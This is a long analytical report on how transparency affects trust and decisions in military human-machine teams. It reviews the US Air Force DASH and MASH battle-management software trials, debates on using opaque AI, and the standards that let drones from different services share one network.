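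Advocates tend to concentrate on one end of the chain. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen and her colleagues argue for the steps from display to decision. They warn that badly calibrated trust can cause catastrophic failures, because operators may misuse a machine or stop using it. Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue for the later steps in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank. They expect human-machine teams to see more, decide faster and better, and let crewed aircraft operate from farther away. Some of these gains depend little on transparency. For example, a cheap drone that flies ahead and draws enemy fire protects the pilot behind it even if she cannot follow its reasoning.

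Part of the argument appears in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. An update to the directive is pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

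### From display to reliance

Laboratory experiments support the claim that displaying information improves understanding. People understood the experimental supply robot's reasons better once they also saw its predictions. But a display may not improve understanding if the explanation only looks informative. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from Rudin in which an image program analysed a picture of a dog and produced heat maps highlighting the parts that counted as evidence for each label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost the same. An operator who saw only the first would probably think she understood the program.

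The US directive requires training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders what a weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But armed forces lack clear guidelines on how much understanding is enough. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, gives this as one reason why commitments to such understanding are under strain in Ukraine and Gaza.

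The evidence that understanding a machine calibrates operators' trust in it comes mostly from questionnaires. Chen and her colleagues note the surprising result that a display showing when a less reliable machine is uncertain can raise operators' trust in it, because they learn that it can detect its own limits.

A single trust score can hide what people are trusting the machine to do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) builds on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that "Can I trust this person?" may be a question about whether the person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Wood imagines a program that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but never checks for civilians nearby. A second program strikes less reliably because its designers made it hold back to spare civilians. Neither is simply more trustworthy. A display that shows only the chance of a hit may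 calibrate the operator's trust in the program's aim, but she will not learn from it whether the program has taken account of people near the target.

Experiments such as those with the IMPACT planner have tested reliance more directly. They link the display to reliance but do not show that trust explains the link. With RoboLeader, the group that trusted the program least made the best decisions.

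Outside the laboratory, an operator may accept a recommendation she doubts because she has no time to check it or no authority to refuse it. Chen and her colleagues list highly reliable machines, inexperienced operators and high workload as conditions that encourage people to trust too much. An operator who borrows an unfamiliar machine in the middle of a battle faces at least two of these, inexperience and high workload. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that better data and more interpretable software will not secure trust unless armed forces also change their organisation and command structures.

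### More correct decisions, or fewer mistakes?

The fourth step, from reliance to better decisions, depends on the same three rates as the earlier calculation for the IMPACT planner. Here r is the machine's reliability, u is the rate at which the operator accepts good advice, and c is the rate at which she rejects bad advice:

share of correct decisions = r × u + (1 − r) × c

Suppose that r is 0.625, u is 0.80 and c is 0.60 (all figures here are invented). The share of correct decisions is 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.60, or 0.725. If a more transparent display raises u to 0.90 and c to 0.70, the share rises to 0.825. But the display takes longer to read, so each decision takes 25 seconds instead of 20.

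| Result | Plain display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct decisions | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Time per decision | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Decisions per hour | 180 | 144 |
| Correct decisions per hour | about 131 | about 119 |
| Wrong decisions per hour | about 50 | about 25 |

With the transparent display, the operator makes half as many wrong decisions, but also about 12 fewer correct ones an hour. If the display added less than about 2.8 seconds to each decision, she would make more correct decisions as well as fewer wrong ones.

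The share of correct decisions is the right measure when the operator has time for every case, as when a staff compares plans for the next day. The number of correct decisions per hour matters more when cases arrive faster than she can handle them and ignoring a case is as bad as getting it wrong, as when many missiles attack a ship. In the example, the transparent display still yields more correct decisions until about 164 cases arrive each hour, and the plain display yields more above that rate.

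The number of wrong decisions matters most when a mistake, such as attacking a misidentified building, does harm that inaction would not. If there are always more cases waiting and leaving one alone does no harm, the transparent display is the better choice when a wrong decision does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

The formula treats u and c as fixed, but both probably fall when an operator is tired or rushed. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether fuller displays slow people down. Even simple aids may not have the effect that designers expect. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre examines software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. It notes that people assume such labels reduce errors and improve ethical decisions in battle, although little empirical evidence supports this.

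### Do better decisions win engagements?

The last step has the least evidence. US Central Command's claim that it could act on ten times as many targets is about a set of new tools, not their transparency. The Air Force's DASH trials tested crews who worked with decision software, but they didn't compare a transparent program with an opaque one.

Good decisions by individuals may not help the force if something else limits it. A ship with eight interceptors can fire only eight, however many correct decisions to fire its operators make. Two operators may also waste an interceptor by each correctly deciding to fire at the same missile, because neither knows that the other has fired. The enemy also reacts. If operators learn to rely on a program to identify radars, the enemy has more reason to build decoys that fool it.

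Results in battle are also a poor guide to the quality of decisions. In *From Reliability to Fit* (US Army War College), Pfaff (2026) points out that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a misleading pattern in the data. He notes that the speed of a decision is easy to measure but its quality is hard to measure. Trials therefore tend to favour speed, even when their designers care about both.

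Pfaff would judge the whole system of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He asks whether it presents relevant information clearly, whether it explains events plausibly, and whether feedback leads people to revise their views. In his account, a force gains an advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, which may mean questioning its own goals. A transparent display can help by making uncertainty visible, but it cannot make a staff reconsider a plan its commander has already announced.

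### Is tested reliability enough?

Some writers doubt that operators need to know how a machine works if tests show that it does. Wood's 2024 paper makes this case for older autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals and guns that shoot down incoming missiles based on their speed and heading. Crews have used such weapons for decades. They need to predict when a weapon will work and when it will not, and they can learn this in training without an engineer's knowledge of the weapon.

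Wood extends the argument to some opaque AI. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, AI pilots outperformed human ones in several respects. Nobody could fully explain the AI pilots' manoeuvres, but Wood considers this acceptable because a fighter in close combat is unlikely to mistake its target.

The formula supports this position for very reliable machines. In the earlier case of a planner that was right 95 times in 100, the operator, when checking, rejected more good plans than bad ones.

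But a test score measures performance only under the conditions of the test. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, ask how well target recognition works once battlefield data drifts away from the training data. They acknowledge that explanations often degrade under the same conditions, so explanations are only a partial answer. An operator may gain more from a plain warning that current conditions differ from the tested ones.

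Hinote observes that no test range can reproduce a wave of hypersonic weapons or a battle over satellites, so some command software will run live for the first time in combat. He also distinguishes tasks by how easily people can judge the result. An experienced planner can quickly see whether a program has matched aircraft to refuelling tankers sensibly. But when a program interprets a contested radio spectrum, people may be unable to follow its process in time, or at all. For such tasks, showing people the program's reasons helps little more than giving them a test score.

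Pfaff argues that tested reliability works well for programs that describe, such as one that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the labels and retrain the program. It works badly for programs that predict enemy intent or propose a plan, because nobody can check the answer in advance. He also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

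Lawyers have a similar dispute. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* discusses whether good test results are enough to justify using a system in attacks, or whether the system is unlawful if nobody can explain its outcomes. Part of the difficulty is that the law forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and a commander cannot judge whether a particular strike would do so from a record of correctly identified targets.

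*Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, offers a standard that both sides could accept. It defines trust as "assured reliance", which rests on clear claims about a system, evidence for those claims and accountability. The evidence for a missile-defence gun could be almost entirely test results, but the evidence for planning software would also have to include the assumptions behind each plan, because often only the commander can tell when one is false.

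### Does speed matter more than understanding?

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want.

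This position combines two kinds of speed. Hegseth wants to measure how quickly the department adopts and improves AI, which is different from how quickly an operator decides in battle. A force can be fast at one and slow at the other.

The case for quick adoption is that adversaries are adopting AI too, and that a force learns about its machines by using them. Nurkin and Siegel also want faster adoption, but with operators experimenting repeatedly in realistic conditions until they know when a machine will fail. Those experiments build an understanding that operators may not gain if they are handed software to meet an adoption target.

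Lindelauf and Meerveld reply that AI must be used responsibly to be used effectively, and that haste undermines missions and public trust. They partly blame inflated marketing, and suggest that companies could keep their systems closed to the market but open them to trusted government auditors under contract. They base their argument on their own research experience, including work on problems in directing drone swarms that have no known optimal solution. They do not compare forces that adopted AI quickly with forces that waited, so their claim about effectiveness is plausible but untested.

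In battle, understanding a program can save time as well as take it. Hinote warns that staff who cannot correct a program's errors while it runs will have to fall back on human-only command, which would slow operations and leave the unit worse off. In the invented example, the operator made about 12 more correct decisions an hour with the plain display. If poor understanding forced her to stop work for one hour, she would lose about 131 correct decisions, which is as many as the plain display gains her in 11 hours.

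Speed also has drawbacks outside the engagement. *Trust by Design?* warns that military AI is shortening the time for decisions and increasing the risk of escalation. A headquarters that responds to a false alarm within seconds may start a fight that a slower one would have avoided.

### Can experienced people use opaque machines?

Wood argues that armed forces should regard people who work with opaque machines as handlers, like those of military dogs. A dog handler cannot explain what happens in the dog's brain, but she knows from long experience what it is likely to do and notices when something is wrong. Wood thinks explanations could even weaken this relationship, because commanders might assume that anyone who can read them can operate the machine, or that training on one system is enough for another. But an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors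 behind a decision, and only someone who knows the particular machine will recognise when to doubt it.

He adds that explanations have no value during a mission when nobody supervises the machine. A list prepared beforehand would have to cover every situation the machine might face, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) set out when it is responsible to use an opaque system. By default, they would leave it switched off. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander should turn to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the critical decisions, and if simpler systems and human subordinates cannot relieve her.

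Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can handle the threats in front of her but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. She could let software analyse her surveillance data, let it launch interceptors when preset conditions are met, or let it run the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones. If she ends the day with plenty of capacity for judgment left, she delegated too much. Wood and Rebera accept that some commanders lack the self-knowledge to decide how much to delegate, and they want superiors to decide for them. They also acknowledge that commanders could lose a skill that they always delegate first, and they see no sure way to prevent it.

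The proposal is philosophical, and no experiment supports it yet. It also relies on a tired commander noticing her own fatigue, which is difficult because fatigue impairs her judgment. The paper itself acknowledges that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months. A handler who has learnt how one version behaves may be wrong about the next.

Wood disagrees with supporters of transparency less than it seems. He mainly criticizes explanations of why a program reached an output, which correspond to level 2 of the SAT model. He wants people to be able to predict what a machine will do, and displays of its plans and expected results help them do so. Wood and Rebera also accept that explanations can help a commander decide what limits to place on a system.

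This approach suits a crew that trains with the same machine for months. It suits a multi-domain network less well, because an operator may receive another service's drone an hour before she needs it. The lending unit could also send someone who knows the drone, so that she can draw on that person's experience, as armies do when they lend a dog and its handler.

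## What have military trials of human-machine teams measured?

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested battle-management software with working crews in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the published figures, software produced plans much faster than people, and the best program in one event produced workable plans about twice as often. The figures do not show whether seeing the software's reasons helped crews make better decisions.

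### Five events in Las Vegas

Most of the operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. At each event, teams of programmers write software for part of the battle managers' job, usually within two weeks. The organisers take each part from the Air Force's Transformational Model, which divides C2 into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

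| Event | Operators | Software teams | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian battle managers | Four companies, one military team | Worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | US battle managers | Six companies, one military team | Ranked the weapons available to destroy a target |
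| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators | Six companies, one military team | Generated whole courses of action, including supporting forces, fuel and timing |
| MASH, May 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force | Six companies, one military team | Did all three tasks in sequence |
| DASH, July 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force | Military and industry teams | Recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action |

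In DASH 1, crews worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the team's average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid options, with an error rate similar to theirs.

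The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official figures for DASH 2. Software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force believes that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

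Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the series, gave a more cautious account that September. He estimated that the software took eight seconds to generate ten plans, while operators took 16 minutes to generate three, but he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025).

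In DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of theirs met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the DASH series, said that the software took less than a minute and that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs.

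The Air Force has published much less about the 2026 events. MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) joined programs from different companies through a government-owned "orchestrator" that passed data between them. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in the same time. That is one crew's experience, and by the second week the crew had more practice and the developers had improved the software. Ohlund said afterwards that the data were still being analyzed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

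The next event took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's account. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The account, published in September, compares runs with and without the companies' software but gives no performance figures (Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

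### How much faster were the crews?

The reported gain in speed in DASH 2 depends on what is counted. By Claude's figures, the software took eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense also allowed for the number of plans and calculated a 400-fold difference. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. That would reduce 16 minutes to one minute, so his figure may include time that people spent using the software, or it may use a different baseline. An airman who took part recalled a baseline of about ten minutes.

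The useful figure for a commander is how long the crew takes to make a choice after a problem arrives. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 comes closest to measuring this because it covers the whole team. Most later figures cover only how long the software took to generate options, which a crew still has to read.

A program that offers 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour gives its crew about 300 options per problem and three minutes to consider them, which is only enough time to check the first few. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and the danger to the crew would depend on how many of those 90 were near the top of the list. The programs ranked their options, but the Air Force has published only overall rates of validity.

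A crew that completes more tasks can also make more mistakes. If it completes six tasks in the time it once needed for one, and the same share of the plans it approves are bad, it will approve six times as many bad plans in that time.

In MASH, each program worked on the results of the one before, so a good score for one program in an earlier event does not show how well a chain of them would perform. For example, if three programs were each right 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time.

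### Is 97 against 48 per cent a fair comparison?

The comparison is between the best program and typical crews. Six companies and a military team took part in DASH 3, but the Air Force has published a viability score only for the top program. A fairer test would compare the best program with the best crew, or the average program with the average crew.

The scenario also put the operators at a disadvantage. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that his team deliberately took them outside their normal training, put them under pressure and gave them one hour. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike, but others were unfamiliar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators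 also worked with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally use.

People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, with details such as each missile's chance of defeating a target. The people often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure. The developers of the best program had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that their software could process them. The 97 per cent score therefore partly reflects their preparation. In a real operation, data from another service might arrive in an unexpected format with no time to clean it. During DASH 2, some programs had failed to recognise particular messages.

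However, there is a good argument for the hard scenario, because multi-domain networks will give operators unfamiliar problems. A test limited to routine air operations would overstate their ability. The 48 per cent may be a realistic score for Air Force crews who must suddenly plan with ships, satellites and jammers. But DASH does not show that software is the best remedy, because more training with the other services' weapons might also raise the score, and no group received such training.

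Another weakness of DASH 3 is that its simulation could not fully include weather, which Claude had mentioned when describing the errors in DASH 2. Staff instead announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A program told that an airfield has closed does not have to work out which sensor can see through cloud. The 97 per cent result is therefore weak evidence of whether the earlier fault would recur.

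The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Henley does not report how many plans the evaluators scored, whether they agreed with one another, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The number of plans matters because a crew that takes 19 minutes over each one finishes only three in an hour, so a few bad plans could change the human score considerably.

"Viable" is also a low standard, because a viable plan may still be worse than another or expose a tanker aircraft to needless risk. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

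### Did any trial vary transparency?

None of the Air Force's accounts describes a comparison between more and less transparent versions of the same software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said his team instead wanted to study how people make decisions, and to find out whether industry had tools that could be bought quickly and whether the Transformational Model was sound enough for suppliers to build to.

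Some of the software was partly transparent. DefenseScoop reports that in DASH 2 it often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. But as the RoboLeader experiment showed, confidence is not evidence of better decisions. Henley presents the operators' growing trust during DASH 3 as a success but does not report whether they trusted the better programs more than the worse ones.

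In DASH 1 the developers chose their own interfaces, so comparing the companies would not isolate the effect of their displays. A company with a clear display might also have had a better algorithm. MASH removed this problem by giving all the programs the same interface. The Air Force could now run the same software with and without showing reasons for its plans, plant errors in some of the plans, and count how many good plans crews accept and how many bad ones they reject. Operators in MASH did look for faults in the software's logic, but the official account does not report what they found.

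The operators also sat near the programmers, suggested changes and saw the results within days. Some airmen coached the developers while the simulation was running. Operators who work this closely with developers learn how a program works and where it fails without needing a display to show them. Most users of a command network would lack that experience, so a battle manager who received the same program from another service might get worse results.

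An operator may also be unable to judge the software's advice. In DASH 2 the options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft for a task that a satellite might do without endangering a crew, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software can suggest the satellite, but an operator who does not know when it passes overhead or what it can see needs that information beside the suggestion.

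DASH 2 also suggests that a display should reveal a program's known faults. If one change could have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to 90 per cent, a single fault caused about two-thirds of that program's bad ones. An operator who knew about the fault could have checked every plan for it. A short warning such as "does not check sensors against weather" might help her more than separate explanations of 300 options.

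### Does the team do better than the software alone?

Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, expects that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently", according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. To test this, the Air Force would need to score people alone, software alone and the two together on the same problems. For DASH 3, it has published viability rates only for people alone and software alone.

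The third could be lower than the second. If crews judged plans as well as participants with the fullest display did in the IMPACT experiment, and the program was right 97 per cent of the time, they would choose correctly in only about 89 per cent of cases. DASH crews may lose less by refusing a good plan, because the software offers them others. They may also know things that the score leaves out, such as that the commander wants to save a particular missile for later.

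This question will matter more as the person's role shrinks. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to create the options, from a human "on the loop", who makes the final decisions after the computer has ranked and sequenced them. His "on the loop" role is more active than the usual one, in which a person supervises a machine and can interrupt it. Even so, a person who only makes the final choice adds value mainly by spotting bad plans, and none of the published DASH figures measures this.

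The battle manager may not be the person who chooses. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and must prepare options for a general who does. The general did not watch the software work and may see only the finished list of options. A trial that ends when the crew submits a plan cannot show whether the commander who must approve it learned the reasons for it and any doubts about it.

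### Workload and other trials

The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected workload data in DASH 2, but the U.S. Department of War published no workload figures. After the July 2026 event, Frost said that a well-designed team "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources", but gave no numbers. The claim is plausible, since software that drafts a plan saves the operator that work. But the operator then has to check the plan, and a commander who sees the operator finish early may assign more work. To be useful, workload figures would therefore need to be published with the number of tasks the crew handled and how well it checked the software's plans.

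Researchers published how often the commander was overloaded in DARPA's OFFSET swarm trials, but they could not show whether a different display would have prevented the overload.

Public figures from elsewhere in the US military also mostly measure speed and quantity, and the targeting figures from US Central Command and the XVIII Airborne Corps do not include an error rate.

Allies have taken part mostly through the American trials. Canadian operators joined DASH 1 and DASH 3, British operators joined DASH 3, and four allied nations observed MASH. The Air Force has not published results by country, so it is unclear whether crews under different national rules of engagement accepted different plans. This matters because a coalition needs software that accounts for those differences.

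The evidence for all five events comes largely from Air Force releases and interviews with officials, not from published studies with full methods. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2, so there is some outside confirmation of how it worked, but not of the scores. The Air Force ran the trials and also wants to buy the software, so it has a reason to publicise the best results.

Scoring will become harder in future events. Ohlund wants to give crews ambiguous problems in which they must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". These problems are closer to what commanders face, but evaluators cannot mark the resulting plans as just valid or invalid. They will have to judge whether a crew understood what it was giving up, which requires a record of what the software showed the crew and why the crew chose its plan.

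## How can autonomous systems from different services join one network?

Before an army unit can use a navy drone, the unit's equipment and the drone must match in six layers: the radio link, the format of the messages, the meaning of the data, the commands the drone accepts, the interface to its autonomy software, and the authority to give it orders. Translation software can resolve many of the technical mismatches, but it cannot settle which commander has the better claim to the drone.

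### Six layers that must match

| Layer | What both sides must share | Main standard or design | Effect of a mismatch on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Frequency, signal and encryption | Link 16; STANAG 7085 for imagery | The soldiers receive nothing directly from the drone |
| Message format | Order and type of the fields in a message | Link 16, Cursor on Target, Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) | Their software cannot read what arrives |
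| Meaning of data | Definitions, units and identities of objects | Data models, such as the Air Force's Battle-network Data Model | Their map shows the drone at the wrong height |
| Commands to the vehicle | Orders for flight, camera and other equipment | STANAG 4586, MAVLink | They can watch the video but not move the camera |
| Autonomy interface | How software that plans the mission instructs software that flies the aircraft | Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) | They cannot load planning software they already know |
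| Authority | Who may order what, and until when | Agreements and orders, with no common technical standard | Two units send the drone to different places |

Link 16 is the main data link between the fighters, warships and air defence units of NATO countries, and it covers both the radio network and the message format. Its users take turns to transmit in short time slots on a jam-resistant radio network. They send tracks, positions and orders as fixed-format messages, known as the J-series, which the US military defines in the standard MIL-STD-6016. Ground forces often use a different set, the Variable Message Format, so a tank and a fighter may be unable to read each other's reports.

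Cursor on Target, which the research organisation MITRE developed for the US Air Force, is much simpler. A short text message gives an object's type, its location and the time when the report applies. Programs can add details, but a receiving program can use them only if its developers knew about the addition.

UCI carries richer messages between aircraft, weapons and command software. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) lists about 20 aircraft and programmes that are adopting UCI, including the Navy's EA-18G jet and MQ-25 drone. The briefing is by the head and the chief engineer of an Air Force group that develops such standards.

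Two systems can read each other's messages and still misinterpret them. In its glossary for drone control, NATO distinguishes absolute altitude, the height above the ground, from true altitude, the height above sea level. If a drone over a 900-metre plateau reports its true altitude as 1,200 metres, software that takes the figure as absolute altitude will place the drone at 2,100 metres above sea level and may route a helicopter through the drone's actual position.

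That glossary belongs to STANAG 4586, which NATO wrote because most drones had their own control stations, radios and messages. In the third edition, the control station and the drone exchange a common set of messages. If a drone uses other messages, a "vehicle specific module", usually from the drone's manufacturer, translates between the two. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition, so some details may have changed. The third edition defines five levels of interoperability:

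- Level 1: receiving the drone's sensor data indirectly, for example through its owner's control station.
- Level 2: receiving the data directly from the drone.
- Level 3: controlling and monitoring the payload, such as a camera.
- Level 4: controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except for launch and recovery.
- Level 5: controlling and monitoring launch and recovery.

Camera control is separate from flight control, so a battalion can point the camera while a ship keeps flying the drone. Small drones commonly use a different set of messages, the open MAVLink protocol. The U.S. Department of Defense's *RAS-A MAVLink Control Link Interoperability Profile (IOP)* (2023) specifies a military version of it.

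NATO acknowledges that compliance with STANAG 4586 alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The agreement does not cover operators' skill or the procedures they follow. Two compliant control stations may also have different displays, and information specific to one type of drone can appear in a separate display. A soldier who borrows a drone may therefore have to learn a new display as well as the drone itself.

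A-GRA is a reference architecture owned by the US government, meaning a published design that fixes the interfaces to which different suppliers' components must conform. In the US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer provides flight autonomy, which covers basic flying, and another company can provide mission autonomy, which covers tactics. For example, the mission autonomy software might plan a route circling a ridge and send it to the flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable along it. The Air Force made the standard public in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

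No equivalent standard covers who has authority over a system. NATO defines handover as the transfer of control from one controlling authority to another, but leaves the conditions to the countries and commanders involved. Two units may both have control stations that can command a drone, but the technical standard does not determine which unit is entitled to command it.

### An army battalion borrows a navy drone

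Suppose an Army battalion near the coast wants to see behind a ridge from 06:00 to 07:00, and a Navy ship has a surveillance drone in the area. Lending the drone to the battalion would involve the following steps.

1. An Army planner enters the place, the time and the reason for the request, which then has to reach the ship's network. If the two networks have different classification levels, a person or an approved gateway must check the request first. If they have no connection, an officer has to radio the request and a sailor has to type it in again.
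2. The ship's commander decides whether she can spare the drone. She may offer video alone (level 2), control of the camera (level 3) or control of the flight as well (level 4). She also sets the area, the minimum height and the time of return.
3. The battalion's radio connects to the drone's, for which it needs a compatible signal and the right encryption keys. NATO treats matching terminals as a precondition for level 2 and above. Without them, the ship can still receive the video and forward it.
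4. The battalion's control station sends commands that the drone accepts. If the drone does not use the standard messages, the station needs the module for that type. NATO notes that engineers may have to integrate and validate a new module in every existing station when a new type of drone joins the pool.
5. The ship offers control and the battalion accepts it.
6. A soldier orders the drone to watch the far side of the ridge. Its mission software plans a route within the ship's limits, and its flight software follows the route.
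7. Video and the positions of any vehicles come back to the battalion. Two drones can both meet level 2 and still send pictures in different formats, so the battalion's software must be able to open this one. It must also work out whether a vehicle the drone has found is one that an Army radar is already tracking.
8. At 07:00 the battalion hands the drone back. If the ship needs it sooner, its commander must be able to recall it and warn the battalion that it is about to lose its view.

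Engineers have to finish the work on radios, modules and formats long before anyone makes the request, because people can only use connections that already exist when it is made.

Forwarded video will often be enough. The Navy's operators stay in charge of a machine they know, and the battalion can ask them by radio to move the camera. Taking control makes more sense when the soldiers need to redirect the drone faster than they can explain what they want, or when the ship is about to sail out of range.

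### Four ways to connect the systems

Armed forces combine four approaches to integration, and each makes them dependent on someone.

| Approach | How it works | Main costs | Whom the force depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Translates messages as they pass between networks | Needs revision when either format changes, and loses what the other format cannot express | The gateway's maker |
| Common standard | Every system uses the same messages and interfaces | Years of negotiation, changes to old equipment, and compliance tests | The body that maintains the standard |
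| Shared data layer | Systems put data in a common store, and others retrieve it | Agreed definitions, access rules and working connections | Whoever runs the store |
| One supplier's platform | One company connects everything through its own software | Licence fees, and the expense of leaving | The supplier |

A gateway is hardware or software that translates messages between incompatible networks. It suits a force with thousands of older radios because they don't have to be replaced. HUNTR, a Curtiss-Wright product, translates between Link 16, the Variable Message Format, Cursor on Target, MAVLink and two other formats, according to Osborn (2026). In a coalition exercise led by the German Air Force, it joined four tactical data systems in one live operation for the first time. These are largely the company's own claims, and no error rate is given. Because formats differ in what they can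 express, any gateway has to drop or approximate some of what it receives, which can include a machine's reasons for a proposal.

The number of translations grows quickly as formats are added. Six formats make 15 pairs, and each pair needs translation in both directions. Engineers can instead convert every format into one internal form, which takes only six converters. But the internal form must hold everything that any of the six can express, or this conversion will also lose detail.

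Curtiss-Wright says HUNTR's support for MAVLink also allows command systems to send mission orders directly to drones. A gateway that relays orders is part of the chain of command, so it has to check who sent an order and whether that person may give it. The company advertises access controls based on users' roles.

Each system needs only one interface if all systems follow a common standard. Liu and Noble estimate that fitting a weapon to an aircraft takes 1.5 years with the Air Force's Universal Armament Interface and 7.5 years without it, and that the standard saves about $22 million. The estimate comes from an office that promotes the standard, and results for weapons may not apply well to autonomous software.

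Standards are slow to negotiate, and they accumulate. JAPCC counts 1,149 NATO standardisation agreements. When a new standard absorbs an old one, suppliers that built to the old one have to adapt. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, the official page for the Air Force's design for sensors and other mission equipment, lists two earlier standards the design incorporates. The Air Force had to write a transition guide for companies that had used one of them.

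In a shared data layer, systems put data into a common store where authorised people and programs can retrieve it. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control works this way, and soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions are testing it. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn that data from many sources goes into a layer that every level of command can access. Previously, a separate command centre had to collect and compare the data.

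Osborn writes that the Pentagon's advances in AI-enabled networks have cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from minutes to milliseconds, although elsewhere in the same article he says seconds. A message may cross a network in milliseconds, but nobody can decide whether to attack that quickly. The officers he quotes say speed and accuracy have improved but give no measurements.

The battalion could find the Navy's video in a data layer, but to steer the drone it would still need commands that the drone accepts. The data layer also needs access rules. JAPCC expects some data to flow freely among allies and some to pass through "gates", because certain countries restrict what others may see. JAPCC also notes that AI programmers spend excessive time making data compatible, and a common data layer moves that work elsewhere without removing it.

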